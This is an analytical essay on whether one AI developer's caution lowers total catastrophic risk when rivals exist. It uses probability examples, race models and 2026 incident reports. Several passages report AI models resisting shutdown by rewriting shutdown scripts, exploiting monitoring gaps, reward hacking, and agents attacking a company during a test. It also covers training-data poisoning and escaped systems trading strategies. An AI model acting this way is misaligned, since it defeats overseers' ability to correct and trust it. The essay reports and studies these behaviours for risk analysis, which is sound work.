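Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity occasionally judge the risk of research by comparing it with work already under way elsewhere. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk of one more may seem fairly low, whereas work on a new virus would bring new risks. This reasoning makes sense for theft, because a thief needs only one laboratory to steal from, but it works much less well for leaks, because a worker in the new laboratory can get infected however many others exist. Williams and colleagues also point out that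 this research takes place under strict regulatory oversight, which AI development lacked when they were writing.

A second escaped AI system could add to the danger in a way that a second virus may not. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour. The systems might even deliberately exchange code and strategies, producing hybrids that are more misaligned and harder to control.

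Suppose the developer's system and the rival's each have a 10% chance of escaping. A catastrophe follows 10% of the time if only one escapes and 50% of the time if both do. If the developer makes sure its own system can't escape, the total risk falls by 1.3 percentage points, from 2.3% to 1%. If the rival is more careless and its system has a 50% chance of escaping, the same precaution lowers the total risk by 2.5 points, from 7.5% to 5%.

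In this example the developer's caution is worth more when the rival is reckless, the reverse of the pattern for independent risks. But the example depends entirely on the guess that two escaped systems would be much more dangerous than one. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility without giving evidence for it, and systems with different aims might equally hinder each other.

### Ordinary accidents

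Williams and colleagues make a related point about less dramatic failures, such as a chatbot that gives harmful health advice or worsens someone's delusions. The more people use the faulty product, the more are likely to be harmed. A company that weakens its protections because a competitor's are weak exposes its own users too, which increases the total harm.

Suppose two companies' chatbots each give dangerous medical advice once in every million health conversations. One company handles 50 million such conversations a month and its rival handles 150 million, so together they cause 200 cases a month. If the first company prevents four out of five of its own cases, there are 40 fewer a month than there would otherwise be, whatever the rival does. If the rival's number stays the same, the total falls to 160.

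The result could be different if the company withdrew its chatbot instead of fixing it. If all its users moved to a rival chatbot that made just as many errors, there would still be 200 cases. If the rival's chatbot made twice as many errors, withdrawal would increase harm. Users can switch products even when they mean no harm, so fixing a product is a more reliable way to reduce harm from such accidents than withdrawing it.

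When a company closes a chatbot, its users move to another chatbot. A model that the company uses only for its own research has no customers to move, so shutting it down if it is misaligned doesn't shift its work to another misaligned model, though it might slow the company and help a rival take the lead.

### Adding up and the weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from those that depend on whoever does least. This distinction helps to compare misuse with misalignment. He illustrated the weakest-link case with a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so building higher than one's least careful neighbour achieves nothing. Cleaning a polluted lake is closer to the sum case, because the water gets cleaner each time a factory stops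 dumping waste, even if the other factories carry on.

When attackers switch freely between models, misuse risk is close to the weakest-link case, while total misalignment risk is much closer to the sum of each model's risk. In the earlier misuse example, attackers succeeded 10% of the time with one unguarded model and 8% with the other, and a safeguard cut either rate to 1%. For comparison, suppose two misaligned systems have a 10% and an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each developer can cut its own system's chance to 1%.

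| Who acts | Fall in attackers' success rate | Fall in the chance of a misalignment catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer only | 2 points | 8.3 points |
| The rival only | 0 points | 6.3 points |
| Both | 9 points | 15.2 points |

The two columns show how much each company can achieve alone. The two safeguards separately achieve 14.6 of the 15.2 points against misalignment, but only 2 of the 9 points against misuse, where the rest depends on both companies acting. The columns can't show which danger is worse because their percentages measure different things.

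Neither risk fits its category perfectly. A misuse safeguard can still do some good when other developers have none. Misalignment risks overlap slightly, so making both cuts reduces total risk by a little more than the sum of what each would achieve alone.

Anthropic's current policy applies something like weakest-link reasoning to catastrophic AI risk in general. In it, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That could be true because the careful developer would lose influence over how AI develops, even if a second misaligned system adds to the danger from the first.

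### When a more obedient model helps an attacker

Reducing misalignment could increase the risk of misuse, which the formula leaves out. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a *Philosophical Studies* paper co-written by Leonard Dung, argues that aligned AI with human-level general abilities would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A misaligned model might fail to do what its users ask, so a model that reliably carries out instructions is more useful to everyone, including a terrorist who has got past its safeguards.

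The paper also treats misaligned AI as a catastrophic risk, so it doesn't conclude that developers should leave their models misaligned. It argues that developers could in principle align their models without making misuse more likely, but that many current techniques, and the improvements expected to them, plausibly do make misuse more likely.

The size of the downside depends partly on whom the model obeys. If a developer wants its model to refuse to help with weapons, a model that does what the developer wants is harder to misuse. But an attacker with the weights could train the model to stop refusing, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b. Better methods for giving a model the intended aims would also help the attacker give it his own aims more reliably.

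With a rival risk of 10%, cutting the risk from the developer's own model, *p*, from 5% to 1% lowers the total risk by 3.6 points. If the training that reduced *p* also made catastrophic misuse more likely, it would still be worth doing as long as that increase was smaller than about 3.6 points. Nobody has measured either the reduction or the increase for a real model.

Rivals' models also affect this balance. If attackers can already get an equally capable model that follows anyone's instructions, a second one gives them little extra help. Alignment is therefore likely to add the most misuse risk when the developer is well ahead of everyone else, because attackers then have no close substitute for its more obedient model.

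Some ways of reducing misalignment risk largely avoid making a model more useful to people who would misuse it. The paper recommends control methods, which limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned, along with better governance and models that are harder to manipulate. Monitoring a research model, restricting its access to the company's systems, or declining to train or run it doesn't make it a better assistant for terrorists.

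If an obedient model is kept inside the company, the people who work there could still misuse it. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, strong controls should stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how they may use such models.

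## Does one developer's safety count if a rival's system may cause a catastrophe anyway?

A developer's care does little good if a rival's system will almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. Some researchers expect this once AI systems far surpass people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever made it. In their view, training gives a system aims that nobody chose, developers can't reliably find out what those aims are, and a system far more capable than people would pursue them at people's expense. If they are right, a company's caution couldn't protect even its own staff once a rival built such a system.

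This claim puts the rival risk, *q*, close to 100% in the formula for independent risks. Suppose a developer's system and a rival's each have a 99% chance of killing everyone, and the developer scraps its own. The total risk falls by less than one percentage point, from 99.99% to 99%, even though the scrapped system was almost certain to kill everyone.

That doesn't make it reasonable to go ahead. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers shouldn't build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. A company would also gain nothing by winning the race if its system caused extinction, since its staff and shareholders would die with everyone else. The risk of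 extinction is a much better reason to seek an agreement that binds all developers than to neglect the danger of one's own system.

### Open-weight models outside any company

The uncontrolled system could belong to anyone who downloads an open-weight model, not only to a reckless company. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 forum post, notes that nearly all research on controlling AI systems assumes an operator who wants to keep control. Someone running an open-weight model may not care. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and asked it to "destroy humanity". It did no serious damage, but the post predicts that every possible use of AI agents will eventually be tried by someone.

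The post argues that one powerful open release removes most of the benefit of everyone else's restraint, because once the public can get even one such model, the risk of loss of control is roughly the same as if every comparable model were open. The developer also can't take the release back or, as *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out, keep the model permanently aligned.

A released model can become more dangerous over time. Meta released Llama-3-405B in July 2024. By February 2025, according to a comment on the forum post, anyone could cheaply train it on about 1,000 examples to make it a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. That wasn't possible when Meta released it, so tests at the time could not have measured what the model would later be able to do.

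The post is largely right about the decision to keep weights private. Suppose 1,000 people want to run an agent without supervision, and three comparable open models already exist. If a developer releases a fourth, some of those people will choose it, but there will still be about 1,000 unsupervised agents. Careless users who mean no harm can switch models just as attackers can, so this kind of misalignment risk behaves much like misuse.

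A developer's other precautions keep more of their value. If its internal model is corrupting the training data for the next one, people running DeepSeek's models at home don't cause that danger and wouldn't recreate it if the developer removed it. The internal model is also likely to be more capable than any model the public can download. When the post's author asked researchers about this in August 2024, most were less worried about open models, usually because they expected the companies' best models to stay well ahead. The author thinks DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made that view untenable. In 2026, open models still lagged closed ones by about four to seven months in measured hacking ability, so for some time a closed model can pose dangers that open ones can't.

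Another comment on the post points out that downloading the weights doesn't give anyone the computers to run many copies. This limit does little to prevent weapons advice, which takes very little computing power. The limit may matter more for loss of control, if an escaped system would need thousands of copies to outdo the people and systems trying to stop it.

Tests suggest that current open models can resist control but can do little once they have done so. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say over the tests or the findings. The model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. People who run the weights themselves would have to add their own guardrails, so the 40% figure is more relevant to them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent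 tests* (2026) describes tests by a Chinese AI-safety group in which DeepSeek's latest model could also disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

But Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. It also warns that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, so the 40% figure may not apply to ordinary use. One uncontrolled copy of this model would probably not be enough to cause a catastrophe. The objection is about its successors, and the Chinese government has not blocked open releases so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials were willing to accept the risks when companies released the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

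### When every system has the same flaw

One developer's care does not reduce the risk of catastrophe if its system and a rival's would always fail together, even if the rival's system is only moderately likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose all developers use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes every system dangerous. A developer that fixes only its own system leaves the total risk at 10%, because the rival's system still has the flaw. If the two systems instead carry independent 10% risks, removing one cuts the total from 19% to 10%.

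Fixing the developer's system saves people only if that system would have caused a catastrophe and the rival's would not. The chance of this is 9% if each system has an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and zero if they share a single flaw, so that either both would cause a catastrophe or neither would.

| How the two 10% risks are related | Total risk at first | After one developer fixes its own system | Reduction |
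|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Partly shared | 14.7% | 10% | 4.7 points |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In the middle row, a shared flaw makes both systems fail 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each system has about a 5.3% chance of failing, independently of the other.

Some evidence suggests that developers' systems share flaws. Many models learn to get a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports that, according to a paper by DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, AI agents already learn such tricks during training. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they attacked Hugging Face while trying to get past a hacking test.

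A shared supplier could also spread a flaw across labs. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that Chinese labs buy training tasks from outside vendors and that many of these tasks are unreliable. Two-thirds of the tasks that the electronics company Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their version history. If a vendor sells the same leaky tasks to several labs, all their models may learn the same shortcut.

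Training text is another possible route. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned about attacks that use as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data. Developers collect much of their text from the same public websites, so one set of documents could end up in several companies' training data.

None of this shows that catastrophic failures would coincide. Two models can show the same bad behavior to very different degrees, and Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model was substantially safer than the version before it. Developers also use different tests, monitoring and limits on what a model can access, so one company might catch a flaw that another misses. The truth probably lies between the top and bottom rows, but nobody has the data to say where.

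A shared flaw also means that one company's accident can warn the others, if the first accident isn't fatal. OpenAI's accident in July, for instance, prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to leave no time for such checks, though there has been time with weaker systems.

If the flaw is shared, the same fix may work for everyone. In the bottom row, the risk stays at 10% if the developer keeps its fix to itself. If it publishes the fix and there is an even chance that the rival adopts it, the average risk falls to 5%.

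### When the first system decides

A different worry is that only the first system may matter. In the earlier example of three developers, each has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. All three are equally likely to build such a system first. If the first system is aligned, it stops any later misaligned ones, but if it is misaligned, everyone dies.

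At least one of the three developers succeeds in building the system 99.2% of the time, and the first system built is misaligned in 90% of those cases, so the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. If one developer withdraws, at least one of the other two still succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. If that developer instead stays and raises the chance that its system is aligned to 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 76%.

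Making the system safer lowers the risk by about 13 points, because a developer that stays comes first about a third of the time, and in those cases the chance of catastrophe drops from 90% to 50%. Withdrawing lowers the risk by less than 3 points. It helps only if neither rival would have built the system (a 4% chance), the developer would have built it (80%), and the developer's system would have been misaligned (90%), which together have a 2.88% chance. Otherwise, withdrawal changes nothing or gives a rival the developer's chance of coming first.

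These results depend heavily on the assumption that an aligned system can stop the others. Suppose instead that any misaligned system is enough to kill everyone, even if an aligned one came first. Each developer then has a 72% chance of causing the catastrophe, since it has an 80% chance of building the system and the system has a 90% chance of being misaligned.

| What one of the three developers does | Chance of catastrophe if the first system decides | Chance if any misaligned system is enough |
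|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| Withdraws | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| Raises its chance of alignment to 50% | 76.1% | 95.3% |

If any misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, an aligned system does no good beyond not being dangerous itself. Withdrawing is then the better choice, because it removes all of the developer's 72% risk, while the extra alignment work only cuts that risk to 40%.

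This helps explain why people who take the danger equally seriously give developers opposite advice. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who expects a safe system to help protect the world would see leaving the race as a wasted opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe current methods offer a 50% chance of alignment, so they think the only useful choice is to stop.

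A developer that stops alone still achieves little if alignment is impossible and its rivals are likely to build the system anyway. If each of the three developers has an 80% chance of building it, the chance of catastrophe is 99.2%. That falls to 96% when one developer stops, 80% when a second stops, and zero when the third does. The last to stop reduces the risk by 25 times as much as the first. This is a strong reason to seek an agreement, and it means that one company's withdrawal is worth most if it persuades others to follow.

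The 76% figure assumes that the extra alignment work doesn't reduce the developer's chance of coming first, but it might well do so. The increase from 10% to 50% is invented. Nobody knows how much one company could improve its odds, or how it would know that it had done so.

### Can a safe system protect people from an unsafe one?

A researcher who works on controlling AI systems raised this possibility in a comment on the forum post about open models. The researcher thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even while others run misaligned models with no safeguards. The safer models can help defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. Amodei likewise expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI.

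If that is right, a safe system can be worth more than no system at all. In the example of two developers with independent 10% risks, withdrawing one system leaves the rival's 10%. If the developer instead makes its system safe, and that system can stop the rival's half the time, the total falls to 5%. If both systems started with the same flaw, fixing one would also cut the total risk from 10% to 5%, whereas without the ability to stop the rival's system it would stay at 10%.

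AI has already helped people defend themselves against an out-of-control AI system, when Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. That was a small test, because the attackers were far from superhuman and people directed the response. Project Glasswing should help too, because fixing a software flaw stops both criminals and misaligned AI systems from exploiting it.

This might not work against a much stronger system. If a rival's model is quietly corrupting its successor inside the rival's own company, nobody else's model could detect it. Some attacks are also much easier to carry out than to stop, and another comment on the post gives biological weapons as an example. A safe model that detects a new virus within hours may still be of limited use if a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

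The defender's model also has to actually be aligned. If it has a flaw that its developer missed and the rival's model shares, the two might fail together. Its safeguards also must not hinder the people under attack, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

The three-developer example requires the first aligned system to keep preventing misaligned ones everywhere, including in other companies and countries, which is much more than defending successfully against a single attack. To do that reliably, a company would need the power to inspect or shut down its competitors' computers, and no AI developer has that power. An aligned system might help in less drastic ways, for example by producing convincing evidence that a rival's model is dangerous, but someone with authority over the rival would still have to act on it.

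So the figures of 76% and 95% are better read as two extremes. The more an aligned system can restrain others, the more a developer gains by staying in the race and aligning its own.

### Do rivals adopt published safety methods?

A developer can also lower the risk from rivals' systems by publishing its safety methods. Amodei calls this part of a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. Suppose the careful developer among the three raises the chance that its own system is aligned to 50%, and its published methods raise the other two developers' chances from 10% to 20%. If the first system built determines the outcome, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 76% to 69%.

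Amodei says that Anthropic influences other companies through competition for staff. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. The pressure is likely to be weaker in China, where developers don't compete with Anthropic for most of their staff.

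Even so, Chinese developers have adopted several practices that Western ones used first. In August 2026 Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 through a tiered programme, Axios reported. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders four months earlier. In November DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish an outside evaluation that included unflattering results. In December DeepSeek published a risk policy, which a company ethics committee will oversee and carry out, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

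This is a change from 2025, when Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks internally, but that Chinese companies did not announce the results. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still gave DeepSeek an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus each. None of the three had published a safety framework. All three received an F for their plans to prevent existential catastrophe, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company's plans received better than a D-plus.

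It is harder to show that Western examples caused the change. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. Chinese state-backed institutions have also been developing their own tests. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an updated assessment of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek could have learned from this work or been preparing for stricter Chinese rules.

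Companies can also use similar words for different aims. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" and warns Western readers not to assume that Chinese companies mean the same thing by safety.

Test results are better evidence than pledges, and they suggest that methods against misuse have advanced faster than methods against misalignment. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while loss-of-control safety stagnated. DeepSeek's later model improved on its predecessor overall, but it rewrote shutdown scripts in 12% of cases even with guardrails on. Guardrails are also easier to copy than a training method that gives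 a model the right aims, but people who use the open weights can leave them off.

A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They also report, from conversations with employees, that project leaders want senior researchers to work on improving capabilities, and that people at these companies widely see slowing development as too costly. Both run a Chinese AI safety community and are seeking money and partners for a project to address the shortage, so they have a reason to stress it. But if their estimate is roughly right, a published method that takes fifty engineers to implement won't help these companies much.

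DeepSeek has also published findings about reward hacking, which a Western developer could use just as a Chinese developer could use Anthropic's.

### When the careless developer is ahead

The distinction between fixing one's own model and helping a rival fix its model matters most when the rival leads. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a company where only ten people are seriously worried about misalignment. Management says the risk matters but will tolerate only safety measures that need few resources and don't get in anyone's way. He contrasts this with a cautious company that wants less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use.

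If the careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks of their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, he advises worried staff at the careless ones to concentrate on preventing their own company from causing a catastrophe, since people at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

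If the first decisive system determines the outcome, a modest improvement to the leader's system can reduce total risk more than a large improvement to one's own. Suppose a careless leader has a 60% chance of building that system first, and a careful company behind it has a 10% chance. If the careful company raises the chance that its own system is aligned from 10% to 50%, the total risk falls by four percentage points. If it develops a method that raises the chance for the leader's system from 10% to 20%, the total risk falls by six points.

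The careful company still can't neglect its own system. If any misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, so can one built by the company in second place. The company can also change its own models without anyone else's permission, whereas the leader may ignore whatever it publishes.

How much the leader would adopt is very uncertain. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter thought 0.3% to 1% was more realistic, suspected that every useful safety measure makes someone's work harder, and thought ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. These are guesses about an imagined company, but the small safety teams that CMLKevin and Sun describe in China are about the size Shlegeris had in mind.

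Rivals are most likely to adopt safety methods that also make their models better. Preventing reward hacking is a promising case, because a coding agent that learns to cheat on its training tasks is both less safe and less useful to customers. CMLKevin and Sun plan to place staff alongside Chinese labs' safety teams to find and repair faulty tasks, and say that several labs are interested. A lab could accept that help without agreeing to slow down or sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's fears.

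## Does holding a model back hand the lead to a less careful rival?

A developer's restraint could raise the total risk. If a careful developer holds back a model for six months, a careless competitor may take the lead, attract the customers and investors who fund the next generation of models, and be the first to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has used this reasoning in its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0, from February 2026, warning that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe".

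Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped governments would be ready to act by the time models became dangerous, but they had moved slowly. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards in the old policy. For example, RAND judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

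### The break-even point

Suppose restraint cuts the developer's own risk from *p* to *p′* but raises the rival risk from *q* to *q* + *e*. The chance that neither system causes a catastrophe was (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) before, and is (1 − *p′*)(1 − *q* − *e*) afterwards. The world is safer if the second figure is larger, which rearranges to

(*p* − *p′*)(1 − *q*) > *e*(1 − *p′*).

The left side is how much the developer's caution would lower total risk if the risk from rivals stayed the same. The right side is the harm from displacement, counting only the cases where the developer's own system wouldn't have caused a catastrophe anyway.

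If the developer's own risk falls from 5% to 1% and the rival risk starts at 10%, the left side is 3.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.99 gives the break-even increase in rival risk, which is also about 3.6 points. So restraint helps unless the rival risk rises above about 13.6%.

| Rival risk at first | Rival risk at which restraint stops helping |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 52.0% |
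| 90% | 90.4% |

If a rival is already very dangerous, a small increase in its risk cancels the benefit of a developer's restraint. The rival's risk can rise further before that happens if the developer removes a larger risk of its own. For example, if the developer cuts its own risk from 20% to 5%, the rival's risk would have to rise from 10% to above 24% before restraint did harm.

The increase *e* depends on how likely restraint is to put the rival ahead, and on how much greater the rival risk is if that happens. Suppose the rival risk is 10% if the rival stays behind and 30% if it gets ahead. Restraint that cuts the developer's own risk from 5% to 1% then leaves the total risk unchanged if it gives the rival about an 18% chance of taking the lead. If that chance is only 5%, the rival risk rises from 10% to 11%, and the total falls from 14.5% to 11.9%.

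The condition is different if only the first system matters. Suppose the developer has a 70% chance of coming first, and its system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 10% for the rival's. The total risk is 6.5%. If the developer cuts its own system's risk to 1%, the total risk falls as long as its chance of coming first stays above about 39%. But if the rival's system has a 50% risk, the developer's chance of coming first has to stay above about 64%, which allows a drop of only about six percentage points.

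### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why competitors might cut safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. In the model, the other teams' systems can't cause a disaster.

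The modeled race also differs from a purely commercial one in how much teams mind losing, a quantity called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win but makes winning worth less. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. At that equilibrium, the most capable team wins in every version, so cutting safety adds danger without changing who wins.

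The table applies the model's formulas to a case where enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability ranging from 0 to 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

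Information about capability is dangerous because teams can use it to tell when recklessness would help them win. A team that discovers it is weak may gamble on low safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind may cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to drop its safety level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. It does at least as well by letting the leader win, since the leader has a 40% chance of success and the second team values the leader's success half as much as its own.

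This is why a developer with a large lead can exercise more restraint. It can give up some speed and still finish first, and a rival would have to take so much risk to catch up that winning would hardly be worth it. If the lead in the example were 0.5, the leader could choose total safety.

The same scoring rule can show when displacement does harm. Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, neither knows its own capability, and the rival's safety level stays fixed.

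| Rival's safety | Careful team's safety | Careful team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 24.5% | 42.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 24.5% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% | 75.2% |

Against a rival with a safety level of 0.5, the careful team lowers the risk by raising its own level from 0.5 to 0.8, even though it wins only half as often. Against a rival with a level of 0.2, the same step increases the risk, because the careful team gives up most of its remaining chance of beating the reckless rival. So the possibility that a rival would take the lead excuses a developer from taking this step only if the rival is a good deal more careless.

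### Would rivals speed up?

When one developer holds back, a rival could take the lead without changing its plans, or it could respond by speeding up or slowing down. Gan (2026) studied this response with a race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab and ruins them all, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model assumed that only the winner is dangerous.

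In Gan's model, three identical labs each choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that if one rule set the pace for all three labs to maximize their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts.

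The labs race because each one gets the full benefit of arriving early but ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two. Competition for the commercial prize matters most, since without it the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12% even if the labs still ignored one another's losses.

Gan's figures imply that if all three labs slowed down enough to arrive a month later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. If only one lab slowed down and the others didn't react, the chance would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, a third as much.

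How rivals react when one lab holds back depends on the size of the prize. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But their odds may also move closer to even, where an extra month's head start makes more difference, which gives them a reason to speed up. With three labs, Gan finds that a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of what each lab has at stake, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the others don't react to a small change, but they slow down partway in response to a large one.

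In that example, one lab's restraint lowers the total risk, though by much less than a common rule would. But the labs are identical, so the model can't represent a careful lab losing its lead to a careless one. It also holds fixed the share of computing power that labs use for safety. When Gan raises that share from 5% to 25% for every lab, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

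Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors bring more danger, with the chance of catastrophe in his model rising from 53% with two racing labs to 81% with four or five. But openness seems to have different effects in the two models. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are without sharing those capabilities, which intensifies the race. Real companies keep many discoveries private or publish them late, so they are probably closer to the second case.

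Other recent models suggest that rivals may be willing to stop together. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If firms can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition. A developer that lets outsiders confirm its pause may therefore achieve more than one that pauses in secret.

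But firms may also wait too long to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose danger depends on how far their capabilities have outrun safety. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if capabilities are only a little ahead of safety, but both race if the gap is large. If the danger is low to begin with, the firms do not sustain a joint slowdown.

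Real people may not behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose unsafe development, even when their private risk could reach 90%, and that falling behind drove them to it. If companies behave the same way, a leader that slows down might make the rival behind it less reckless, but might become reckless itself if the rival overtook it. Companies with boards and billions of dollars at stake may behave very differently from participants in an experimental game, though.

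### How much time does care cost?

Losing the lead to a less careful rival is a serious worry only if restraint delays a developer enough to change who leads. Many safety measures cost little. Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a large developer might spend $25 million on testing a model for dangerous abilities. He based this on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar tests, METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth of that. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1% of the training cost.

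Alexander allows another 1% for a second round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% rise in costs reduces that to about 9.8 times. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, so the rules would shorten America's lead by roughly three to six days.

By the same conversion, ten measures that each added 10% to training costs would use up five to ten months. Alexander accepts that costs on that scale could decide a close race. But he thinks chip exports matter far more, since one proposed sale of advanced chips to China would have cut America's advantage to about twofold.

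*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply, accepts most of his points but argues that direct spending understates the burden of compliance, because reviewers also slow down the people whose work they review. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and the reply argues that they slow the business by much more than 2.5%. Compliance work might also deter some young researchers whom labs want to hire, and rules tend to grow once they exist.

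On this view, the answer depends on how quickly AI improves and how durable the American lead is. If AI systems soon start improving themselves and China is close behind, every month might matter, but if America has a lasting tenfold advantage in computing power, being six months slower might be fine. One reader of the reply doubted that being first would secure the lead even with self-improving AI, because a rival a few months behind could improve faster and overtake the leader.

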